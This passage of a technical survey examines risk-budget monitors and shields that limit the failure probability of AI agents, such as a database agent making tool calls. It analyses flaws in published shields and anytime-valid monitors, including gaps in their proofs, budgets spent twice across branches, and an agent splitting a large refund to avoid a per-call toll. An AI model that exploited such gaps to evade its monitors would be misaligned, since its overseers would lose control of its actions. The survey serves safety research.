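The proof has a gap, because it leaves out the risk of the recovery policy's own actions. Take a limit of 10% and two steps with a share of 5% each. At the first step, the shield rejects the proposed action, and the recovery policy acts with a 9% risk. At the second step, the recovery policy could avoid all further risk, but the task policy proposes an action with a 4.9% risk and the shield permits it. Both assumptions hold, yet the total is

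$$0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.049 \approx 13.5\%.$$

The theorem becomes correct if the shares add up to at most the limit minus the recovery policy's initial risk, which leaves 1% for the shares in this example. The bound then holds because the recovery policy's remaining risk doesn't change on average while that policy acts, and a permitted task action raises it by at most that step's share. If the recovery policy starts with no risk, the theorem is already correct.

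Goodall and Belardinelli find equal shares too conservative and suggest an adaptive version. The shield starts with the whole limit as its budget, subtracts only the immediate risk of each action, and rescales the rest. It uses the remaining budget as the threshold at every step. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because the thresholds no longer add up to the limit.

The adaptive version needs a reserve in every possible next state, and checking the average isn't enough. Suppose the limit is 4% and an action with no immediate risk leads to one of two equally likely states. In one, the recovery policy can avoid failure entirely. In the other, it still fails 8% of the time. The average is 4%, so the action just fits the limit. In the good state, the budget is still 4%, and the agent can spend all of it. The total is

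$$0.5 \times 4\% + 0.5 \times 8\% = 6\%.$$

To stay within 4%, the shield would have to give the bad state a budget of 8% and the good state nothing.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with the 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, which assigns budgets state by state. Both shields were given the exact transition probabilities. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the 2025 shield's lower reward to the agent having far more to learn, since it has to choose a budget for every possible next state along with each action. The rule itself can't explain the lower reward, because in principle assigning budgets by state allows every safe policy. RECREG met the required safety level in three environments. In the fourth, 95.1% of episodes were safe against a required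 96%, a shortfall of about one standard error.

They also tested RECREG on tasks where the agent sees only images and a neural network predicts what will happen. They fixed the threshold at 1% per step for these runs, which lasted 1,000 to 27,000 steps. Over a run, the thresholds add up to far more than 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the results are purely empirical. In one navigation task, adding the shield to the learning method reduced the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005 and the reward from 22.2 to 17.3.

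### Budgets under an uncertain model

Assigning budgets by state requires the probability of each next state, which a designer rarely knows exactly. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each probability with a range. They treat the run as a game in which the agent chooses the action and an imaginary opponent chooses the least favourable probabilities within the ranges. The shield permits an action, along with a budget $B(s')$ for each next state, only if

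$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,B(s') \le B_{t-1},$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all probabilities within the ranges and failure again counts as 1. Each budget must also cover the lowest risk the agent could achieve from that state against the same opponent.

In the earlier database command example, 0.25% is left to divide, and a dangerous state with a probability of 10% gets 0.3%. Each safe state can then have 0.244%. If the monitor knows only that the dangerous state's probability is between 5% and 15%, it must plan for 15%, and each safe state gets 0.241%. Uncertainty about which safe state comes next reduces the allocations very little here.

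Uncertainty about failure itself uses much more of the budget. The researchers compute their ranges from samples with a standard confidence interval for proportions. If an action never fails in 20,000 samples, the upper end of its 95% interval is still about 0.018%. A monitor that subtracts this amount for every call uses up a 1% budget after 54 calls, unless the designer can show on other grounds that some calls can't cause a failure.

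This shield bounds a probability under every model within the ranges. The theorem also ensures the agent always has a permitted action. When the reserves are exact, the shield allows every policy that is safe under all those models. For the real environment, the guarantee depends on the true probabilities lying within the ranges. The researchers chose the sample sizes and intervals to give 95% confidence that they do.

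They compared the robust shield, which uses ranges for the estimated probabilities, with one that treats the estimates as exact. With small and moderate samples, the shield without ranges often fell short of the required safety level. The robust shields met it but earned less reward until the samples were larger. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds. That is too few to confirm a failure rate of a few per cent, so the theorem is much stronger evidence for the bound than these measurements.

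### A limit on expected cost

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) doesn't use a model of the environment. Its method, ProSh, learns a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. Every state carries a budget, and the policy assigns a budget to each action it might take. The shield raises any action's budget that is below the critic's estimate for that action. If the average of these budgets then exceeds the state's budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the state's budget. If the state's budget doesn't cover even that action, the agent takes it anyway.

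After an action, ProSh sets the new budget to the amount attached to that action, minus the critic's estimate for the action, plus the critic's estimate for the resulting state. The budget is therefore larger if that state is worse than expected and smaller if it is better. If the critic is exact, and ignoring discounting, the new budget is on average the attached amount minus the immediate cost. ProSh can therefore assign budgets by state without knowing the transition probabilities.

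ProSh limits an expected discounted cost, though, and not a probability. Discounting multiplies a cost that arises after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If $x_0$ is the starting budget and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, the theorem bounds the expected discounted cost by

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, a cost of 1 for the first failure would make the expected cost equal to the total failure probability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 600 adds only 0.0024 to the discounted cost, so a limit of 0.01 would allow an agent that is certain to wipe the database at that step. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 reduces this problem but increases the error term. A critic error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

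The proof treats $\Delta$ as given. For a neural network, $\Delta$ is the worst error over states that the agent may never have visited, so nobody can measure it directly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore also tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with average cost limits of 5 or 10. ProSh stayed under the limit throughout training on two speed tasks, and after a short initial period on two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary. The results were weaker on two tasks that involved driving to a goal past hazards. On one of these, ProSh's average cost was below the limit, but the researchers describe every method as unsafe except one that earned almost no reward.

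### Pricing an agent's tool calls

The closest match to the database agent's monitor comes from insurance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a runtime that puts a price, the *toll*, on every tool call with lasting effects. The contract fixes a safe default for each call in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed change instead of dropping a table. The toll is the risk of making the call minus the risk of taking the safe default, or zero if the difference is negative. Chen measures risk by the size of possible losses, with extra weight on large ones.

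Calculating the exact toll for every call would take too long, so the gate uses an upper bound. If the upper bound fits the budget, the runtime executes the call and subtracts the upper bound. Otherwise it blocks the call, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. Let $c_t$ be the true toll and $B_0$ the starting budget. If all the upper bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

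$$P\Big(\sum_{\text{executed calls}} c_t \le B_0\Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The bound holds because the gate never subtracts more than $B_0$ in total and each true toll is at most the amount subtracted. Chen notes that all the statistical difficulty is in the assumption that the amounts subtracted are valid upper bounds on the tolls. A common way to compute such bounds from past data can fail when the agent reacts to the bounds.

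The theorem limits the sum of the tolls but doesn't directly limit the probability of a failure. To limit that probability too, we can count a failed run as a loss of 1 and any other as 0, and use the ordinary average as the measure of risk. We can also calculate each toll as if the agent took only safe defaults afterwards. If the defaults can't cause a failure, each toll is at least as large as the conditional risk, and the total failure probability is at most $B_0 + \delta$. A budget of 0.8% with $\delta$ at 0.2% would then meet the 1% limit.

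This argument fails if the defaults are risky, because Chen's runtime deducts only the risk above the default from the budget. Halfway through a migration, the default of stopping might carry a 0.3% risk of losing records. A command with the same risk would then have a toll of zero. The runtime could permit many such commands without using any of the budget, while the probability of a failure kept rising.

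Chen also addresses agents that split one large action into many small ones. The toll can depend on the total exposure so far, such as the amount already refunded. Each new refund is then charged the increase in a price based on that total, and these charges add up to the same amount however the agent divides the refund. This works only within one *underwriting boundary*, a set of actions counted together under the contract, such as a single company's refunds in one currency over a fixed period.

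Chen's companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), shows how hard it is to apply this in a working system. It sorts tool calls into seven classes and sets the toll to zero for three of them: reads, writes that only add data, and payments below a cap. An agent could therefore avoid the toll on a large refund by splitting it into small ones, unless the runtime adds them up before classifying them. Zero-toll actions also count toward a bound on total failure. The database agent's 992 reads carry a combined risk of about 0.1%, so a monitor that doesn't deduct for each read should subtract that amount from the 1% before the run starts.

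Chen tested the runtime on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded agent runs from retail and airline tasks. In all four settings, the runtime refused most actions at low budgets and released more as the budget grew. The budget needed to release half of the agent's priced authority varied 22-fold between settings, so a designer can't simply copy a budget from one application to another.

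In a live test, three language models proposed actions on a real database, and none caused a loss at low budgets. This shows that the gate worked, but it is weak evidence that the tolls were true upper bounds, because a gate that refuses most risky actions prevents losses even when its tolls are wrong. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a refusal.

### The designs against the valid rules

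The last column assumes that each design's risk estimates or model are correct, except where it says otherwise.

| Design | What it limits | How the budget changes | When it runs out | Bound on total failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-Sulu Planner, Ono and colleagues | Probability over the planned run | Shares stay fixed | No plan | Valid |
| Online risk allocation, Barbosa and Löfberg | Probability over each plan | Full limit returns at every step | No plan | None for the whole run |
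| Risk Budget RHC, Huang and colleagues | Probability, up to $\rho_0 + \delta T$ | Subtracts the charge, adds $\delta$ | Emergency stop | Valid if $T$ is known or $\delta = 0$ |
| RECREG with fixed shares, Goodall and Belardinelli | Probability over the run | Shares stay fixed | Recovery policy acts | Valid if the shares leave room for the recovery policy's initial risk |
| RECREG with a remaining budget, Goodall and Belardinelli | Probability over the run | Rescales after each safe step | Recovery policy acts | Valid only with a reserve in every next state |
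| Robust shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Probability under the worst model in the set | Assigns budgets to next states | A permitted action always remains | Valid if the set contains the true model |
| ProSh, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Expected discounted cost | Assigns budgets using a learned critic | Takes the action rated safest | None |
| Actuarial runtime, Chen | Sum of tolls | Subtracts an upper bound | Blocks, uses the default or asks a person | $B_0 + \delta$, if tolls measure failure probability and defaults are riskless |

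## How much freedom can a safe monitor leave the agent?

A monitor can keep the total failure probability low by refusing almost everything, so a valid budget is useful only if it leaves the agent enough freedom to do its work. Ideally, the monitor would step in only when the agent would otherwise exceed the risk limit. Heck and colleagues prove that no monitor can always do this, and work out how close a monitor can get to this ideal.

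The total failure probability depends on what the agent would do in every situation that might arise, but the monitor sees only the ones that occur in the current run. Suppose the database agent finds unpaid invoices and proposes a risky mailing. Whether the mailing keeps the total within the limit depends partly on what the agent would have done if it had found no unpaid invoices, which the monitor can't learn from this run.

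Heck and colleagues model the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. At every step, the agent gives the shield its probability of taking each action. The shield either accepts these probabilities or restricts the agent to the safest actions, those that minimize the chance of eventual failure. A *policy* is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions, and it is safe if its total failure probability is within the limit. A shield *allows* a policy if it never changes the policy's choices.

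### Why safety and full freedom conflict

Ideally, a shield would make every agent safe and allow every safe policy. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Any chance of failure on any branch then exceeds the limit, so the shield can check each action without information about what the agent would do on other branches.

Heck and colleagues show that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no such shield exists in some environments. Their example has a 50% limit and five states: a start, a left state, a right state, failure and a safe end. The first action leads left or right with equal probability. In either state, the agent can take a cautious action, which ends the run safely, or a risky one, which always leads to failure.

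A policy that takes the risky action only on the left, or only on the right, fails half the time, so it is safe. A policy that takes it in both states always fails.

Suppose a shield has both properties, and apply it to the policy that always fails. When the run goes left, the agent proposes the risky action. If the shield changes this action, it must also change it for the safe policy that is risky only on the left, because the history and the proposal are identical. If the shield accepts the action, it must change the risky action on the right, or the agent would always fail. It must then also change that action for the safe policy that is risky only on the right. Either way, the shield interferes with a safe policy, so it cannot have both properties.

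The argument also works for small limits. For a limit of 1%, the first action could fail, go left, or go right with probability 0.5% each, and otherwise end the run safely. Taking the risky action in only one of the two states gives a total risk of exactly 1%, and taking it in both gives 1.5%.

A shield can't distinguish two policies until they behave differently. If it allows both, it must also allow a policy that copies one of them on some branches and the other on the rest. This combined policy can be unsafe even if both originals are safe.

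The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has both properties. The theorem doesn't rule it out because their agent assigns budgets to the possible next states in advance. To take the risky action on the left, the agent has to give the left state a budget of 100% and the right state nothing before the run reaches either state. This gives the shield the information it lacks in the theorem. A language model that proposes one tool call at a time doesn't assign budgets in advance, so the monitor has to divide the risk for it.

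### Shields that ignore past risk

Many probabilistic shields avoid the problem by basing each decision only on the current state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced the *δ-shield* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. For each action, the shield computes the lowest probability of failure the agent can still achieve after taking it. It permits the action if δ times that probability is no higher than the safest action's probability. With δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits every action.

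This rule compares each action's risk with that of the safest action, not with a limit on the whole run. If the limit is 1%, δ is 0.5, and the safest action has a 1% risk, the shield permits an action with a 1.4% risk, even though no later caution can bring the total back to 1%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, including one whose risk exactly meets the limit. Heck and colleagues use examples like these to prove that, for any δ strictly between 0 and 1, the shield can be too loose in some cases and too strict in others. They also test an additive version, which permits an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by no more than a fixed margin.

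Jansen and colleagues knew that their shield didn't bound the total risk. It computes the probability as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, and they warn that a series of bad choices could still cause a failure with high probability. They considered assuming the worst about later choices instead, but this could leave the agent with no permitted action. They also suggest loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress, which allows extra risk without recording it.

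The shield was still useful in practice. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without it, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to avoid being surrounded.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) argue that a shield should ignore past risks. In their example, the risk limit is 10% over four steps, and a policy meets it if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A shield could permit the action whenever a safe continuation exists, permit it only if the agent hasn't taken it before, or never permit it. They prefer the first option because a shield that remembers past risks blocks actions over dangers the agent has already avoided, and because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

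However, an avoided danger still counts towards the total, for the same reason that a monitor can't renew its budget after a safe step. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred shield would permit the risky action at every step. If that action has a 10% risk, taking it four times brings the total risk to 34%.

### What a single branch can show

To take the past into account, Heck and colleagues define the *incurred risk* of a run. Let $v(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure from state $s$, and let $q(s,d)$ be the lowest achievable probability once the agent has made choice $d$ there. The incurred risk up to step $t$ is

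$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} P(\text{path to } s_k)\,\big[q(s_k,d_k)-v(s_k)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the extra risk the agent adds in a given state by not making the safest choice. Multiplying it by the probability of reaching that state gives its contribution to the total risk, measured from the start of the run. For example, a choice that adds 10 percentage points of risk in a state the agent reaches 5% of the time adds 0.5 percentage points to the total.

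The *optimistic shield* permits a choice as long as the incurred risk is at most the limit minus $v(s_0)$, the unavoidable risk. In effect, it assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices on every branch the run didn't take. This shield allows every safe policy, because a policy's extra risk is the sum of its contributions on all branches, and if that sum is within the limit, so is the contribution on any one branch.

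But the optimistic shield doesn't keep the total risk within the limit. In the five-state example, the risky action on the left contributes $0.5 \times 1 = 50\%$, which just fits within the limit. The shield permits the risky action on the right by the same calculation. This uses the same budget twice, as in the coin-flip example, and the agent always fails.

The problem grows with the number of branches, because even a failure that is certain on a very unlikely path adds almost nothing to the incurred risk. The database agent would reach such paths after a few queries, since each query can return many different results. The shield provides only the weaker guarantee that, on any single branch, its decisions match those of some safe policy.

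The *pessimistic shield* makes the opposite assumption, that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on all other branches. It starts from the highest possible failure probability and tracks how far the agent's choices on this branch have reduced it. The shield permits only the safest actions until this worst-case probability is within the limit. This keeps every agent safe, because the agent either takes only the safest actions throughout or is allowed a riskier one only once the worst case for the whole run is within the limit.

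One of Heck and colleagues' examples shows both calculations. An agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose an action with a 10% risk or one with no risk, and in the last, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The total risk is therefore between 10% and 27.1%, and the limit is 20%. In the first state, the agent proposes the risky action half the time.

This choice raises the lowest achievable total from 10% to 14.5%. The optimistic shield allows it because it uses 4.5 of the 10 available percentage points. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the highest possible total falls only from 27.1% to 23.05%, which is still above 20%.

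In the five-state example, the pessimistic shield blocks the risky action on both sides. The agent never fails, but all of the 50% risk that the limit allows goes unused.

### Saturated shields

A *saturated shield* keeps every agent safe and is as permissive as it can be, in the sense that allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. In the five-state example, one saturated shield permits the risky action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. There are others in between. For any $p$ from 0 to 1, the shield can let the agent take the risky action with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right, which gives a total of at most

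$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 50\%.$$

When $p = 0.5$, the monitor keeps its 50% budget unchanged in both states. It allows an agent that takes the risky action half the time in each state, but blocks one that always takes it in one of the states.

Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield for any limit. Such a shield is rarely unique, and in this example no saturated shield allows everything that another does. The designer therefore has to choose one by deciding where the agent most needs the freedom to take risks.

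The method makes this decision from records of what the agent tends to do. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices one at a time. For each choice, it computes the highest total failure probability that any agent could reach if the shield also permitted that choice. If that probability is within the limit, the method adds the choice permanently. Otherwise, it leaves the choice out. The shield is safe at every stage, and it agrees with some saturated shield on the recorded choices.

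The order of the records matters because risky actions of little value, if they come first, can use up the allowance before the method gets to the useful ones. Heck and colleagues suggest first filtering the early choices through another shield.

### Changing the shield during a run

After each run, the method can also update the shield to allow choices that the agent proposed and the shield blocked, as long as the expanded shield is still safe. Every run stays within the limit because a single shield, chosen before the run starts, covers all the branches the run could take. This means the agent has to wait until a later run to make a choice that the shield blocked.

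Updating the shield at every step would avoid that delay. As soon as the agent proposed a choice, the method would check whether it could safely add that choice. Heck and colleagues prove that updating this way can permit unsafe policies, even though every shield it produces is safe.

The counterexample uses the same five states and the policy that takes the risky action on both sides. The starting shield permits only cautious actions. Suppose the run goes left and the agent proposes the risky action. The method checks a shield that permits this action on the left but still requires caution on the right. That shield's worst-case total risk is 50%, so the method adopts it and the agent fails. If the run goes right instead, the method starts from the same cautious shield and, for the same reason, adopts one that permits the risky action only on the right, so the agent fails in every run.

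Either shield would be safe if it were used on both branches. However, the method uses the left-hand shield only in runs that go left, and the right-hand shield only in runs that go right. No single safe shield reproduces this combined behaviour over all runs.

The check is wrong because it measures the worst case from the start of the run. A monitor could safely replace its shield mid-run if it compared the old and new shields from the present state, as the rule for replacing a plan does. On the left, the starting shield has a worst case of zero and the new one 100%, so the monitor would reject the change. Under this rule, an update can move allowance between future branches, but not from branches the run has already missed.

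### How much freedom the shields left in practice

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management task in which a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out, and drone deliveries on a small map and a large one (about 87,000 states). In each environment they ran a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They set three limits per environment: 5%, 10% and 20% for the corridor, and 1%, 5% and 20% for the others.

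The table shows selected results. "Allowed" is the average share of actions that the shield permitted over the first 50 steps. The constructed shield is the one built from records of a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

| Environment and agent | Limit | Failures without a shield | Classical shield: allowed | Additive δ-shield: failures / allowed | Constructed shield: failures / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
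| Power management, greedy | 1% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / about 100% | 1.0% / 79.2% |
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 10.0% / 20.2% |
| Small drone map, timid | 1% | 1.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% / 72.8% | 1.0% / 83.0% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / about 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Large drone map, random | 5% | about 100% | 76.2% | 10.1% / 76.4% | 5.0% / 76.5% |
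| Large drone map, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit. The worst case was the greedy agent in power management, where the shield permitted practically everything and the failure probability was 0.479 against a limit of 0.01. In other cases it blocked as much as the classical shield. With the greedy agent on the large drone map, it stayed within the limit and permitted more than the constructed shield, but a designer can't count on such a result without first computing the total risk for the particular agent.

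Every environment had some policy with no risk, so the original δ-shield blocked every risky action and behaved just like the classical shield. None of the tests covered a situation like the half-finished database migration, where even the safest behaviour carries some risk.

The pessimistic shield kept to the limit but permitted almost exactly what the classical shield did, so allowing some risk had no practical benefit. With the optimistic shield, the random agent in the corridor failed about 73% of the time under all three limits. Heck and colleagues tested this shield in simulated runs of 50 steps, so the measured rates probably understate its failures over longer runs. In power management, the shield permitted almost all of the greedy agent's actions, yet the measured failure rate was about 16%, compared with 47.9% for the same agent without a shield.

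The constructed shield never exceeded the limit, but how much freedom it added depended heavily on the limit. In eight of the nine combinations with a 1% limit, it permitted less than five percentage points more than the classical shield. In the ninth, the timid agent on the small drone map, it permitted almost 28 points more. Gains were often much larger with a 20% limit. Tracking risk across branches may therefore add little freedom for a monitor with a 1% limit unless the agent's useful actions carry very small risks.

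The version that learned between runs usually permitted nearly as much as the constructed shield, and it handled at least 700 decisions per second in the main tests. It slowed down as runs got longer, to about 300 decisions per second for 200-step runs on the small drone map, which is still fast enough to check tool calls.

A bigger obstacle for the database agent is that the constructed shield permits a recorded choice only after exactly the same history. Two runs of 1,000 calls on a live database would almost never share a long history, so most recorded choices would never apply again. Heck and colleagues also built shields that depend only on the present state, so their records can be reused much more widely. In power management, these shields did about as well as those that use the full history, and sometimes better. But for the greedy agent on the large drone map with a 20% limit, the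 present-state shields permitted only 16.0% of actions, compared with 74.3% for the constructed shield. A possible compromise is a shield that uses the last few steps, which Heck and colleagues define but leave for future work.

All these shields require a fully known model, because the incurred risk depends on the probability of every path and the check on a constructed shield depends on the probability of every next state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how an unknown model reduces the agent's freedom further. Suppose the data show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, so the agent may never collect the data that would show the risk is 10%. The agent can collect that data if the shield assumes 10% and allows the action, but the true risk may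 be 30%.

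## What does anytime-valid inference guarantee?

A valid budget rule keeps the total failure probability within $\alpha$ by a special case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. Statisticians use the same inequality to analyse data as they arrive, without deciding in advance how much to collect. These methods are called *anytime-valid* because their guarantee holds at all times simultaneously. An adaptive monitor seems to need this kind of guarantee, but most anytime-valid methods limit something other than the probability of a failure.

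### Ville's inequality

Let $M_0, M_1, M_2, \ldots$ be a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

To prove this, we can freeze the quantity when it first reaches $1/\alpha$. The frozen version is still a supermartingale, because it follows the original up to that moment and doesn't change afterwards. Its expected value at any step $n$ is therefore at most 1. At step $n$, the frozen version is at least $1/\alpha$ in every run that has reached the level and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least $1/\alpha$ times the probability of reaching the level by then. That probability is therefore at most $\alpha$. This holds for every $n$, so the probability of ever reaching the level is also at most $\alpha$.

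For example, a gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Reaching $8 takes three wins in a row, which has a probability of 1/8, exactly the limit for $\alpha = 1/8$. Without borrowing, no other strategy gives a better chance, even one that adjusts each stake to the results so far. The gambler who always stakes everything has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having at least $8 after the tenth toss, because most who reach $8 lose it soon after. A bound for one fixed moment can therefore be far too low for the whole run.

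For a monitor, the supermartingale is the remaining budget divided by $\alpha$, with the budget counted as 1 after a failure. It starts at 1 and reaches $1/\alpha$ if the run fails, so by Ville's inequality the total probability of failure is at most $\alpha$. The inequality also limits how often the budget can grow large. A monitor can assign some possible next states budgets well above the original $\alpha$, but if $\alpha$ is 1%, at most 2% of runs can ever reach a budget of 50%.

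Control engineers prove safety in the same way with a *barrier certificate*. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a function $B$ of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected next value no higher than its current one. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least $1 - B(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. A certificate with $B(x_0) = 0.01$ therefore gives the same guarantee as a 1% budget, but a designer finds the certificate before the run, while the monitor computes its budget from the history during the run.

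### Evidence as winnings

Suppose the database agent also drafts replies to customers, and the company wants evidence that fewer than 10% of the drafts contain an error. A reviewer checks the drafts one at a time. An anytime-valid test treats each check as a bet against the hypothesis that the error rate is 10% or more.

The reviewer starts with an imaginary $1. In the version that Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use, each draft multiplies this wealth by

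$$1 + \lambda(\theta - R),$$

where $\theta$ is the rate under test, here 10%, and $R$ is 1 if the draft contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, $\lambda$, can be anything from 0 to $1/(1-\theta)$, which keeps the wealth from going negative. The reviewer may change $\lambda$ before each draft in light of everything seen so far, but not after seeing the result.

With $\lambda = 1$, a clean draft multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and an error multiplies it by 0.1. If exactly 10% of drafts contain errors, the expected multiplier is $0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, and with more errors it is lower. The wealth is therefore a non-negative supermartingale whenever the hypothesis is true, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A wealth of $20 is therefore strong evidence that the error rate is below 10%. Starting from $1, the wealth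 reaches $20 after 32 clean drafts in a row.

The reviewer's wealth is an *e-process*, which is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. The measure stays valid no matter when one stops looking at the data. Formally, an e-process is a non-negative process that, if the hypothesis is true, never exceeds some non-negative supermartingale whose expected starting value is at most 1.

An ordinary test fixes the sample size first. If the reviewer commits to 29 drafts and finds no errors, the result is also significant at 5%, because $0.9^{29} \approx 4.7\%$. The bettor needs three more drafts, but can look after each one and continue after an error. After one error, a total of 56 clean drafts is enough to reach $20. A reviewer who planned on 29 drafts, found an error and then tried again with a longer sample would have had two chances of a false result instead of one.

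When a standard 5% test is repeated on growing, normally distributed data, five equally spaced looks raise the probability of a false result to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With no limit on the number of looks, a false result is eventually certain. Dividing the 5% among the looks avoids this, but the reviewer must then set the shares beforehand, much as with a fixed-share monitor.

The same bets also give a running estimate of the error rate. The reviewer can use the same drafts to bet against every possible error rate at once, ruling out a rate once the bet against it reaches $20. The bet against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate is never ruled out. The rates that remain after each draft form a range, and statisticians call the series of ranges a *confidence sequence*. With $\lambda = 1$ throughout,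 100 drafts without errors rule out every rate above about 3%. If one of the 100 contains an error, the upper limit is about 6%.

### False alarms, error rates and total failure

Ville's inequality can support quite different promises, depending on which quantity is the supermartingale.

| Method | What stays below the limit | What a 1% limit still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Probability of an alarm when the hypothesis is true | Any number of failures without an alarm |
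| Error-rate control | Share of released outputs that are wrong | Ten failures in 1,000 calls |
| Risk budget | Probability of any failure during the run | A failure in one run out of 100 |

A test limits false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that read a language model's output as it appears and raise an alarm if it looks unsafe. It defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of flagging a safe output, and treats missed detections as a separate risk. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitors kept false alarms within the limit but caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

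On maths problems, the monitors built on e-processes flagged wrong solutions later than simple thresholds, which caught them about halfway through. One e-process monitor also exceeded its false-alarm limit at the two strictest settings with one of the models. That monitor builds its e-process from probability densities estimated from data, and errors in those estimates can break the supermartingale property.

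Two simulations by Cao and colleagues show that alarms don't always correspond to failures. Both use an e-process to test whether a barrier certificate still fits the system, with a 5% limit on false alarms. In one system with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. In another, 42.9% of runs became unsafe, and stopping each run at its first alarm reduced this to 22.7%. A designer could not have predicted that remaining failure rate from the 5% limit.

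Error-rate control is closer to what the database agent needs because it counts actual mistakes. But like any limit on a long-run failure rate, it still allows some failures, so it is too weak for a run in which even one is unacceptable.

### Limiting errors among released answers

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) presents a method for this kind of limit. Its running example is a hospital whose own language model answers clinical questions. Under a contract, at most 5% of the released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The model keeps learning from local data, so past error rates may not apply to its next answers.

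The method gives each answer an uncertainty score and releases it if the score is below a threshold. In the experiments there are 15 candidate thresholds, each with its own e-process. The hypothesis under test is that the threshold lets through too many errors. If an answer's score is below the threshold, it multiplies the wealth by

$$1 - \lambda(F - \alpha),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes. This is the bet from the previous example with $\theta = \alpha$. If the score is above the threshold, the wealth doesn't change. The bet therefore measures errors only among the answers that the threshold would release, whereas Xu and colleagues control the average over all inputs.

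A threshold qualifies once its wealth is high enough. The required wealth is 15 times higher than for a single test because there are 15 chances of a false result. The method uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified, and releases nothing until one does.

Let $N_T$ be the number of answers released by round $T$, and $R_T$ the share of them that fail the check. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, at every round $T$ with at least one release,

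$$R_T \le \alpha + \bar\nu_T + c_1\sqrt{\frac{\ell_T}{N_T}} + c_2\frac{\ell_T}{N_T}, \qquad \ell_T = \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log\log(eN_T + e).$$

Here $\bar\nu_T$ is an allowance for drift in the model's error rate, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unspecified constants. The proof requires the model and its scores to be predictable, so an answer's result can influence only later rounds. A more permissive threshold must never have a lower error rate than a stricter one, and a safe threshold must stay safe, up to the drift allowance, until the next scheduled restart of the tests.

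If $c_1$ were 1 and $\delta$ were 0.1, the square-root term alone would add at least 15 percentage points to the hospital's bound after 100 answers and at least 1.5 after 10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5% at every moment, and its bound is very loose early on. Khosravi and Huo used $\delta = 0.1$ in their experiments, so the theorem guarantees the bound with 80% probability.

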